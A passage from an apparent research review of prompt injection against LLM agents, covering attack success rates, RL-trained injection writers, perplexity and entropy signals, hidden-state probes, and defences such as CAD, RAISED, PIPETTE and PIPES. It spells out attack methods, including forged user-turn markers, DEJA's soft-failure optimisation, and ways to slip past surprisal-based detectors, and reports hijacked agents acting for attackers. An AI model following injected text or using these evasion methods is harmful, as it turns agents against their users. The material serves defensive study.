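Across ten models, resistance ranged from 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 94% for Claude Opus 4.7, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks in the original benchmark (73%) but resisted only 27% of distractors, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved almost as many tasks (70%). In most failures, the agent did the user's task and something extra. Because the distractors are harmless, the failure rates probably overstate how often the same agents would follow a damaging request. An agent with incomplete instructions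 might also reasonably guess that everything in the file is part of the job.

### The same text in different places

An attacker can also make a request more plausible by changing where it appears. Guo and colleagues built 30 long tasks in which an agent reads many kinds of source, and put the same injection in each source in turn. They counted only the runs in which the agent read the injection. As a coding agent, GPT-5.4 followed the injection about 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in the project's code or data files.

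The effect varied by goal. An instruction to list every file on the system succeeded in 86% of runs from the README and 30% from a data file. An instruction to delete a system file never succeeded, wherever it was placed. The README's influence may have come partly from the user's request, which told the agent to look through any setup notes and documentation before starting. In TAB, by contrast, agents followed distractors in data files (72.8%) at least as readily as those in code comments (52.5%). Those data files also held information the agent needed, which may have given them the authority a README normally has.

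Guo and colleagues then compared the effects of placement and wording. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections against GPT-4o, much as AutoInject does, and tested it on attacker goals and user tasks that were not in its training data.

| Text and placement | New attacker goals | New user tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, random source | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Fixed template, source that worked best in training | 34.7% | 77.1% |
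| Learned text, same source | 62.7% | 81.8% |

For new attacker goals, the learned wording added 28 points and the better placement added 9. For new user tasks, placement added 38 points and wording about 5. The tests had only 30 and 24 cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but neither factor had the larger effect in both tests.

The same experiments varied how much the training reward depended on an LLM's rating of how coherent, self-contained and authoritative the injected text was. When the rating's weight rose from 0 to 1, success on new attacker goals fell from 62.7% to 30.3%. On new user tasks, success was 81.8% at a weight of 0, 48.5% at 0.5 and 83.3% at 1. The pattern is so uneven that chance differences between training runs are as good an explanation as coherence making injections weaker. The rating also rewards sounding authoritative, which is different from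 sounding like an ordinary document.

Guo and colleagues' tests from October 2026 also show how much current models differ. The table gives success rates for the fixed text, averaged over all sources.

| Model | Coding | Office workflow | AgentDojo tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
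| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The template printed in the paper addresses the agent as GPT-4. If every model received it unchanged, the wrong name may have lowered some of these rates, as wrong names did in AgentDojo's original experiments, though it evidently didn't protect Gemini 3.1 Pro.

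An agent that rarely follows a fixed injection can still follow one written for its task. GPT-5.4 followed the fixed injection in 0.3% of runs with AgentDojo's tools. An attacker trained only on GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three handwritten templates in the same places never worked. The agent still completed 88.9% of the user's tasks, the same as with no attack. In the published example, the injection forges the marker that opens a user's turn, presents the attacker's goal as an additional task to do first, and then repeats the user's request step by step. To write it, the attacker has to know what the user asked for, which someone posting a public review usually would not.

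## 2026: What perplexity and entropy reveal about an attacked agent

Most of the attacks described so far were reported without measurements of how predictable the text was (perplexity) or how uncertain it left the agent (entropy). Several teams have measured one or the other on poisoned documents, faulty tool results and hijacked agents. Perplexity often fails to separate attackers' text from honest text, and the honest text sometimes has the higher perplexity. The entropy results seem to conflict. Two teams found that entropy rises when an agent is disturbed or hijacked, while another found almost no change.

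### Perplexity of tool descriptions and documents

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a provider who rewrites a tool's description so that agents call the tool more often. An LLM proposes a new name and description, and the attacker measures how often an agent picks the tool across 100 user requests. The LLM then uses that figure and its earlier attempts to propose another version. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version the agent picked most often.

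With five suitable tools per task, each should get about 20% of the calls. The attack raised the targeted tool's average share to 81.6% on DeepSeek's chat model, 73.6% on gpt-oss-20b and between 34% and 51% on four other models.

The team scored the descriptions with GPT-2 large. The attackers' descriptions had a lower average perplexity than the originals, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. No upper limit on perplexity would separate them, and a lower limit would penalise honest text for being predictable. The paper's abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce the bias, but this result doesn't support that claim.

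Length may explain part of the difference. The attackers' descriptions were typically much longer, and a model usually predicts later tokens more easily because it has more context. When Sneh and colleagues plotted length and perplexity together, the attackers' descriptions and the originals formed mostly distinct clusters. Perplexity may therefore be useful alongside length, at least until attackers start writing shorter descriptions.

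Poisoned documents can have higher or lower perplexity than clean ones. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the malicious documents for FiQA, a set of financial questions, had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 154.1 before the attacker repeated the malicious passage and 14.4 afterwards. Clean documents averaged 46.6.

*Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack that inserts a short string into an existing document. The string raised the perplexity of the attacked documents, but they stayed within the normal range for collections of about 50,000 documents. Deleting the 100 highest-perplexity documents would probably not have removed them. A defender who had the earlier version of a document, for example from a wiki's edit history, could see the rise.

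### Soft failures, and an AUC below 0.5

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, measured the perplexity of documents designed to disrupt LLM systems. Their attack, DEJA, targets systems that retrieve documents before answering. It is meant to cause a soft failure, meaning a fluent, relevant reply that doesn't answer the question. An attacked system that is asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California" discusses the song and mentions conflicting accounts but commits to none. A user would probably blame this on gaps in the documents.

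The attacker adds one document per question. It begins with the question itself, followed by a passage full of relevant vocabulary, so that the retriever ranks it highly. The rest gives the model reasons to hedge, such as a supposed disagreement among sources. An LLM improves this last part by revising and combining five candidates for up to ten generations. Another LLM gives each resulting answer a usefulness score u, where 4 or more is a good answer and less than 2 amounts to a refusal. The fitness of a candidate is

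F = 1 / (D + 0.01), with D = |u − 3|, multiplied by 1.5 if u > 3.5.

An answer that scores 3.2 gives a fitness of 4.8. A near-refusal at 1.5 gives 0.66, and a useful answer at 4.5 gives 0.44. The search therefore avoids both useful answers and refusals, which users would notice.

Across three datasets and three small open models, DEJA turned 80% to 98% of good answers into soft failures with one of the two retrievers tested, and at most 14.5% into refusals. GPT-4.1 mini scored answers both during the search and in the final evaluation, which could inflate these rates, though the team reports that human ratings supported its scores. Documents written to attack Llama-2-7B also caused soft failures in 67% of cases on GPT-4.1 mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

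DEJA's fitness function has no fluency term because the team expected LLM-generated text to be fluent anyway. They checked this by computing perplexities with Llama-2-7B.

| Dataset | Clean passages, mean perplexity | DEJA documents, mean perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

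Here, the AUC (also called AUROC) is the probability that a random DEJA document has higher perplexity than a random clean passage, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On FiQA, the DEJA document had the higher perplexity in only about 20% of pairs, so a filter that rejects high perplexity would discard clean passages first.

An AUC well below 0.5 is still useful because the filter can be reversed. A filter that rejected low-perplexity passages on FiQA would have an AUC of 1 − 0.197 = 0.803, which is better than the ordinary filter's 0.760 on HotpotQA. But on HotpotQA the reversed filter would score 0.240. The defender would need examples of the attack to know which direction to use for each collection. Zhang and colleagues add that the reversed filter would penalise the most reliable clean passages.

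Mean perplexity is misleading here. On HotpotQA, the DEJA documents have a slightly lower mean than the clean passages, but higher perplexity in 76% of pairs of one DEJA document and one clean passage. Both can be true if a few clean passages with very high perplexity raise the clean mean. On Natural Questions, the standard deviation is 101.1 for the clean scores and 2.1 for DEJA's. That narrow spread might be a better sign of an attack than the perplexity level, but an AUC doesn't capture it because it only measures whether one group tends to score higher.

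### Surprisal given the context

All these scores treat the text as if it stood alone. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, scored each tool return x twice, once given only the tool's schema (the formal description of the tool) and once given the whole history as well:

S₀(x) = −(1/|x|) · log P(x | schema)

S₁(x) = −(1/|x|) · log P(x | schema, history)

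G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

|x| is the number of tokens, so S₀ and S₁ are mean surprisals. The history includes what the user said and what earlier tools returned. It usually makes a return easier to predict, so G should be negative for an honest one.

Suppose a 200-token return includes a payment identifier, a string of arbitrary characters whose total surprisal is 20 nats given only the schema. If the true identifier is already in the history, the model can assign a copy much higher probability, and the total might fall to 1 nat. A false identifier would still have a surprisal of 20 nats given only the schema, but perhaps 22 with the history, because the history shifts probability toward the true one. Replacing the true identifier with the false one therefore raises the identifier's contribution to G from (1 − 20)/200 = −0.095 to (22 − 20)/200 = +0.01, but S₀ stays the same, so ordinary perplexity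 would not detect the change.

The team, led from Aalborg University, tested the idea on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop. In each task, they altered the tool result that gave the details of a customer's order. They replaced it with an error message, changed the order's status to another valid status, or changed the payment identifier to a well-formed one that wasn't the customer's. Of the 114 tasks, 53 were suitable, and some of those lacked one of the fields. The table compares each fault with the unaltered result in the same place.

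| Fault | S₀ rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

G was negative for all 53 honest returns. For the false identifier, G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier appeared word for word in the history, and in none of the six where the agent had not yet looked it up. A false status was harder to detect, and G did little better than chance, because the contradiction usually followed from the shop's policy or the customer's description of the order.

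These faults were generated from templates and were not attacks. A deployed detector would also have no honest return for comparison, so it would have to set a threshold on G itself. Xu and colleagues predict that irrelevant text would raise G much as a contradiction does, which might expose a booking request among a dentist's reviews. They also predict that a misleading note would produce no signal if it contradicted nothing, such as a plausible statement about the shop's returns policy that no other tool can confirm. They tested neither prediction. DEJA's invented disagreements among sources would probably produce no signal either, unless the history already settled the question.

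### Entropy in disturbed runs

The benchmark mentioned earlier for keeping disturbed tasks solvable is the work of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*. They used logs of real interactions to identify common kinds of noise, such as contradictory requests from users and missing or misleading results from tools. An LLM generates noise of these kinds, and the team optimised its system prompt θ:

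maximise L(A, N(x; θ)) over θ, subject to N(x; θ) leaving the task solvable.

Here x is a user message or tool return, N(x; θ) is the disturbed version, and L is the performance lost by a strong reference agent A, such as one based on o3. After tuning the prompt, the team used it unchanged for every model. In the terms of this literature, this is a static, black-box attack tuned on one agent and transferred to others.

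Across 24 models, the noise reduced scores by an average of 20.8%, apparently as a share of the original score. On τ²-bench, the mean success rate of the listed model configurations fell from 64% without noise to 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise. Models that reason at length were often less robust than those that don't. Wang and colleagues found that these models sometimes mistook the noise for an important signal and built a logical but wrong argument around it.

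The team then measured entropy at each step of 50 runs. Without noise, entropy fell as the agent approached a solution. With user noise it started high, and with tool noise it stayed relatively high from the middle of the run on.

Wang and colleagues note that this is a correlation. A disturbed agent makes slower progress, and an agent earlier in its task might be less certain even without bad data. At step 10, for example, a clean run may be almost finished while a disturbed one is still looking for the order. The largest losses came from tools that failed to execute, the least subtle disturbance. Missing or redundant information did less harm.

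Two studies without attackers show how hard it is to interpret entropy after a tool result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, compared the mean token entropy of an agent's reasoning just before and after each tool call. An LLM judged whether each call was useful. With a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by an average of 0.025 nats after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar difference, though its entropy hardly changed after poor calls in mathematics tasks.

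Li and colleagues judged the tool call, whereas Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, judged the final answer. They found that entropy often fell after tool results, whether or not the run ended in a correct answer. Some long, wrong runs had low entropy throughout. A tool result that seems to settle a question can make the agent more certain even if the result is false.

### Hijacked agents and their internal states

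Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, measured entropy during successful attacks. They ran nine open models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with four types of injection, giving 576 cases per model. The table shows four of the models, and its last two columns cover only the hijacked runs.

| Model | Runs hijacked | Malicious call was the very next action | Mean token entropy |
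|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 92% | 0.373 nats |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97% | 98% | 0.345 nats |
| Qwen-3-14B | 82% | 99% | 0.194 nats |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 0.034 nats |

Zhu and colleagues describe the entropy of hijacked agents as abnormally high and interpret it as hidden hesitation. Their comparison with normal runs comes from plots for three models. Hijacked and normal runs start out alike, but the hijacked ones become more uncertain and more varied over later turns. Since the malicious call nearly always comes straight after the injection, some of the extra uncertainty may appear only after the agent has acted.

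The entropies are low in absolute terms. A mean of 0.345 nats corresponds to a model splitting its probability 89% to 11% between two tokens at every position, and Gemma's 0.034 corresponds to a split of about 99.5% to 0.5%. Gemma and Llama were both hijacked every time, although their entropies differ by a factor of 11, so entropy evidently doesn't show which model is easier to hijack.

The agents' written reasoning contained few signs of hesitation either. Qwen-2.5-14B's reasoning showed no sign of it in 66% of hijacked runs, and in only 6% did the agent use words of resistance, such as "suspicious", before complying.

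The team's detector uses the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its output, rather than words or entropy. It is a logistic regression trained to distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones. With false alarms allowed in 5% of normal cases, this probe caught 86% to 100% of hijacked cases, depending on the model, when it was applied at the point where the poisoned tool result enters. For Qwen-3-14B, the rate fell from 97% to 53% when the probe was applied as the model was committing to a tool call. A probe that works better before the decision may be detecting the injected text more than any hesitation over what to do.

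The probe may also be recognising patterns in the conversation, which is less useful than recognising the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined similar probes on six open models, also in AgentDojo. In the usual evaluation, a classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any information from the model. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns.

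To check for this, the pair compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. Ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the retrained probes still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, their false alarms stayed rare, but they flagged only 58% of attacks stripped of their formatting.

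Zhu and colleagues trained different probes, but if their hijacked and normal runs differ in position or length, part of those probes' near-perfect score could come from the same shortcuts.

### Entropy over 17 actions

Xu and colleagues also measured action entropy right after each faulty return. The agent could call any of 16 tools or reply to the customer. They computed the probability of each of these 17 actions from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. The model apparently wrote no reasoning between the return and the action.

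The agent was almost never undecided. Its median entropy after honest returns was about 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of ln 17 = 2.83. This is about the entropy of an agent that gives one action 99.94% and another the remaining 0.06%. The entropy was below 0.01 in 31 of the 53 tasks. The next table covers the other tasks, where the entropy had some room to fall.

| Fault | Cases | Entropy fell below 0.01 | Preferred action changed |
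|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| False order status | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| False payment identifier | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The error message usually made the agent more certain, because the obvious response was to look up the order again. The false status caused the largest increases in entropy. In two cases it raised entropy from below 0.01 nats to above 0.5, once by 1.20 nats. At later steps, the median change in entropy was within 0.0011 nats of zero for every fault.

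The false status, the fault that G could not detect, also had the most worrying effect on behaviour. In the steps from the fault onwards, the error message changed the agent's preferred action 28 times, and 16 of those changes were to tools that read the shop's records again. The false status changed it 15 times, never to one of those tools. Nine of its changes were to tools that alter the records, eight of them to the same tool.

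The team used only Qwen3-8B for scoring, and it didn't control the run. They replayed the correct sequence of actions and checked at each step what the model would have done. Two steps after the fault, the model's preferred action differed from the correct one in a third to a half of tasks even with honest returns, so the later figures are weaker evidence of how the agent would behave on its own.

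### How these findings can all hold

Both Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found higher entropy under noise or attack, while Xu and colleagues found almost no entropy at later steps. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Zhu and colleagues call their measure decision entropy, but they average it over tokens. Suppose an agent's response has 95 tokens of reasoning with an entropy of 0.3 nats each and 5 tokens naming a tool with 0.005 nats each, for a mean of 0.285. If an injection makes the reasoning's wording less predictable and raises its entropy to 0.4 nats per token, the mean rises to 0.380, although the agent's choice of tool is as predictable as before.

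The average can also hide real indecision. If the same agent is evenly split between two tools at a single token, the split adds at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats there and raises the mean over 100 tokens by only 0.007. A monitor that tracked the mean would hardly register this, even though the choice of tool is the most important one in the response.

A median near zero across runs can also hide a few runs in which one false field left the agent badly confused, as in the two false-status cases. In a live run, a confused agent may make a poor tool call, read an irrelevant result and become more confused. This accumulation may account for part of the sustained rise in AgentNoiseBench, but replaying the correct actions prevents it.

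A bad observation can make an agent confused or confidently wrong, and only confusion raises entropy. Chen and colleagues' experiments with IterInject fit this pattern, since entropy was high only in borderline cases. Average entropy over many attacked runs could go up or down depending on how many were borderline. Reasoning models that rationalise noise, as in AgentNoiseBench, could end a run with low entropy and a wrong answer.

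The agent's confidence before the attack probably matters too. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested injections on Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions. The injections shifted these probabilities but seldom changed the decision. When the correct action started with a large lead and the malicious text was embedded in a longer observation, only 1 of 468 attacks succeeded. The low success rate may be partly due to the longer observation, not just the large lead.

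### What attackers and detectors can use

These results weaken the case for the objective J = H − λ·s, which rewards action entropy and penalises the mean surprisal of the injected text. An attacker who has an LLM write the text may not need the penalty, since DEJA's documents overlapped with clean ones without it. If a penalty is useful, it should probably apply to the text's surprisal given the agent's history. An attacker could keep this low by not changing values already in the history and making false claims only about things the history does not cover. To do this, the attacker would need to know some of what the agent has already read, and the author of a public review rarely does.

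Maximising H is also a poor way to cause disruption. Confusing an agent that starts at 0.005 nats is hard, and confusion isn't necessary. The attacker could instead maximise

1 − π(a | c, o′), subject to S₁(o′) ≤ s_max,

where a is the action the task calls for, c is the context so far, o′ is the altered observation and s_max is the highest surprisal the attacker will accept. In the dentist example, an injection that moves 97% of the probability from answering the user to reloading the reviews leaves the action entropy at 0.17 nats. This objective would rise from 0.03 to 0.99. It rewards confusion and confident error alike, though the attacker needs to know the right action, and a task may have several.

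A detector with a fixed perplexity limit can still catch gibberish, but it would have failed against DEJA. Scoring observations given the history looks more promising for detecting forged identifiers. An agent's own model can compute S₁ as it reads the observation, so the main extra computation is a second pass for S₀. The method might detect a payment record that gives a known customer a different identifier. It would have no earlier identifier for comparison if the customer were new, and it could not distinguish a genuine change of payment method from a forgery.

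A rise in entropy is a reason to look more closely at a run, but ordinary tool failures and vague user requests also cause it, and a run without a rise may still be under attack. It may be more informative to track which action gains probability than how spread out the probabilities are, especially if the agent turns to a tool that changes records after reading a stranger's text. In the Aalborg data, though, the total probability of such tools was too small right after the fault to be a reliable signal, and the changes appeared over several steps. Zhou and Wang's monitor of reasoning style also follows the run over several steps and needs no token probabilities.

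## 2026: Defences and how they hold up against attackers who adapt

An attacker can usually pass a perplexity filter by having an LLM write the injection. Defences from 2026 use more information, such as what the user asked for, who wrote each part of an observation and what the agent is about to do. They stop nearly all injections written in advance, but more get through when the attacker keeps revising the text.

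He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that researchers use "adaptive" for two different attackers. The first knows how the defence works. The second may know nothing about it, but tries a text on the defended agent, sees what happens and rewrites the text. A defence that resists the second attacker may still fail against the first.

### Removing sentences that don't fit

A request to book an appointment is normal in an email from a dentist's receptionist and strange in a review. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector called CAD that judges each sentence of an observation against the user's request and the surrounding text. It uses an embedding model φ, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. If q is the user's request, s the observation and sⱼ one of its sentences, CAD describes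 the sentence by two vectors joined together:

xⱼ = [ φ(sⱼ), φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ) ]

The first vector represents the sentence alone. The second represents how the sentence changes the meaning of the request and observation as a whole. A small neural network converts the 2,048 numbers in xⱼ into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and the software deletes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5. The method resembles comparing surprisal with and without the agent's history, but it uses meaning instead of predictability.

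An LLM wrote CAD's training data, using examples from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The team tested the detector on the same three suites, so AgentDyn is a fairer test. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and the training data included none of its tools or goals.

### How AutoDojo changes the ranking

The team took its adaptive attacks from AutoDojo. For each of the attacker's tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the injection over six rounds. After each round it receives feedback on how the text fared against the defended agent, but no information about how the detector works or its threshold. The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is a classifier, DataFilter is an LLM that strips instructions from data, PromptLocate looks for the injected passage, and Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent's tool calls.

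| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo, static | ASR on AgentDojo, adaptive | Tasks completed with no attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed with no attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% | 20.0% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.5% | 6.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
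| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 48.3% |

Under adaptive attack, PIGuard falls from joint first to seventh of the eleven defences tested. In the banking suite, the attack success rate against it rises from 0% to 56%. Progent's rate barely changes, probably because its rules about which tools an agent may call don't depend on the injection's wording. But with Progent the agent completes only 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, so the rules evidently block much legitimate work. The gap between Progent and CAD under adaptive attack is too small to be meaningful, since CAD's rate has a 95% interval of ±1.65 points across training runs.

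The adaptive column can understate the risk. AgentDojo's fixed text succeeded more often than AutoDojo's rewritten text when there was no defence, and twice as often against PromptLocate. A real attacker could try both and keep whichever worked, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk, though it may still be too low.

CAD also does worse with other agents. With the open model Qwen3-235B, 3.8% of static attacks and 34.3% of adaptive ones succeeded in the Slack suite. On AgentDyn's daily-life tasks the figures were 8.5% and 48.5%.

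Liu and colleagues tried to harden the detector with adversarial training, which adds disguised injections to the training data. One version shifts each malicious sentence's vector slightly in the direction that best hides it from the detector, even if no real sentence has that vector. The other uses paraphrases written by an LLM. In both, a weight α sets how much the disguised examples count:

L = α·L_disguised + (1 − α)·L_original

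The two versions gave similar results. These are the figures for paraphrases, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| α | AgentDojo, adaptive ASR | AgentDojo, tasks completed with no attack | AgentDyn, adaptive ASR | AgentDyn, tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

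At α = 0.05 the detector stops every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it deletes so much that the agent can do almost nothing. Lowering α doesn't always help. With Qwen3-235B in the Slack suite, a detector trained on shifted vectors with α = 0.0025 let through 1% of static attacks and 36% of adaptive ones, slightly more than the untrained version did.

CAD adds little or no running time. Tasks run with it took 0.91 times as long as with no defence on AgentDojo and 1.05 times as long on AgentDyn, where DRIFT and DataFilter both took about 3.2 times as long. CAD's main structural weakness is that it can only keep or delete whole sentences. If an attacker puts a request in the same sentence as a fact the agent needs, CAD has to let the request through or delete the fact.

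### Training the agent to behave as if the injection were absent

A developer who controls a model's weights can also train it to resist injections. Most such training rewards the model for not following instructions in observations and gives it little practice in following legitimate ones. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained this way sometimes stop just before finishing a task. In one case, the user asked the agent to change a password without further help. The undefended model fetched the verification code and changed the password, while the defended one asked the user for the code.

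Their method, RAISED, begins with a frozen copy of the model. This copy invents small tool-using tasks, including many that require acting on something a tool returns, and solves them. It then writes injections for the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. A second copy, the student, learns to predict what the frozen copy predicted before the injection was there. At each token i of the recorded solution, the training minimises

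KL(qᵢ ‖ p(· | h′ᵢ)),

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution over next tokens on the clean history, p is the student's distribution, and h′ᵢ is the same history with or without the injection.

Suppose in the dentist task the frozen copy assigns probability 0.97 to answering the user and 0.01 to booking an appointment. After an injection, the student assigns 0.30 to answering and 0.68 to booking. If the remaining 0.02 is unchanged, the divergence is 0.97·ln(0.97/0.30) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.68) ≈ 1.1 nats, and training reduces it towards 0. On clean histories, the same loss keeps the student close to the original model.

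In the next table, each cell gives the result with no defence, with the earlier trained defence SecAlign++, and with RAISED.

| Model and benchmark | ASR | Utility with no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5 / 1.1 / 1.0% | 84.5 / 77.3 / 83.5% | 64.0 / 74.8 / 80.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4 / 1.0 / 1.6% | 61.7 / 45.6 / 60.0% | 55.5 / 46.2 / 55.5% |
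| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 11.7 / 4.0 / 0.5% | 48.5 / 50.2 / 50.2% | 39.9 / 47.7 / 46.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 17.6 / 7.8 / 1.9% | 25.0 / 22.2 / 25.0% | 19.6 / 20.7 / 25.4% |

With Gemma, RAISED is about as secure as SecAlign++ and keeps nearly all of the utility that SecAlign++ loses. The developer has to generate the tasks and train the model, but the finished agent needs no extra model calls.

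However, all these attacks were static, and a defence that stops static attacks may still fail against attackers who adapt. SecOPD is also trained to learn from a teacher given the clean context. In He and colleagues' tests of it on Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks succeeded in only 0.5% of cases on AgentDojo, but an automated search succeeded in 30%. RAISED uses different data and a different training procedure, so it might resist adaptive attacks better, but tests with static attacks can't show whether it does.

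### Training against a wider range of attacks

PIPETTE trains the agent on attacks that another model generates. It first compares two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which learn by reinforcement learning. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%, but PISmith's attacks made worse training data in three of four comparisons. In one of these, which trained the agent by reinforcement learning, the highest ASR among three unfamiliar attacks was 47.5% after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

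He and colleagues suspect that such attackers find a few tricks that work and then reword them. Their attacker therefore earns a reward for new tricks. An LLM describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. The software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. For each new injection, another LLM rates how fully the known strategies explain it, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The reward for novelty is

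r = 1 − E if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

A successful attack that known strategies explain almost completely (E = 0.9) earns a reward of 0.1, while one they barely explain (E = 0.2) earns 0.8. Rebuilding the dictionary every so often stops the attacker from earning repeated rewards for the same discovery.

The agent then trains on the collected attacks. Before each action it has to check whether the latest observation tries to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. It earns a reward for completing the user's task without the attacker's. Each token y of its output also gets a score,

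r(y) = ln [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to follow it) ].

If the first token of a booking call has a probability of 0.01 under the first instruction and 0.5 under the second, its score is ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.9, and training makes that token less likely. Scoring each token gives the agent more precise feedback than a single result for the whole run, which would be the same for an agent that obeyed the attacker and one that gave up.

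The team trained on AgentDyn and tested on 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. They attacked with two search procedures, TAP and a genetic search, each with about 250 attempts per pair.

| Model | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Utility under attack, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
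| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

With no attack, PIPETTE changed the share of completed tasks by −1 to +3 points on the four models tested. On Qwen3-4B, it changed token use by −28% to +16%, depending on the suite.

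These results are strong, but the attacker was fairly weak. The model that rewrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and although it learned from the defended agent's behaviour, it had no instructions about PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the two checks could write text meant to pass them, for instance by presenting the booking as something the user's request requires. The test was also small, with each case accounting for 2.5 points, and an early stage of the agent's training had used some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks.

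### Checking where data comes from

All the defences so far look for instructions or their effects. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) shows how an attacker can use a false claim instead of an instruction. In its example, a user wants to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and a competitor's is rated 4.5, and the attacker controls only the tags on its own listing. When the attacker used the tags to tell the agent to choose its restaurant, a guardrail that inspects actions blocked the purchase. When the attacker instead used them to claim that the platform had updated the rating to 4.9, the agent placed the order and the guardrail approved it, because the user wanted to buy from the top-rated restaurant.

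PIPES screens each tool result before the agent reads it. For structured data such as a restaurant listing, it works as follows:

1. The software splits the result into fields. It checks numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options against their expected format and then treats them as trusted.
2. Each free-text field has a short contract, written in advance, that states who controls the field and what it may describe. Tags come from the merchant and may describe the food.
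3. An LLM checks whether each free-text field exceeds its contract or contradicts a more trusted source. The false rating fails both tests.
4. The software removes any field that fails.

A contract for emails or web pages would have to permit almost anything, so PIPES also uses the agent's history. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the history indicates what the email should say and who should have sent it. An email from someone else with other instructions fails the check, and the software removes the whole message.

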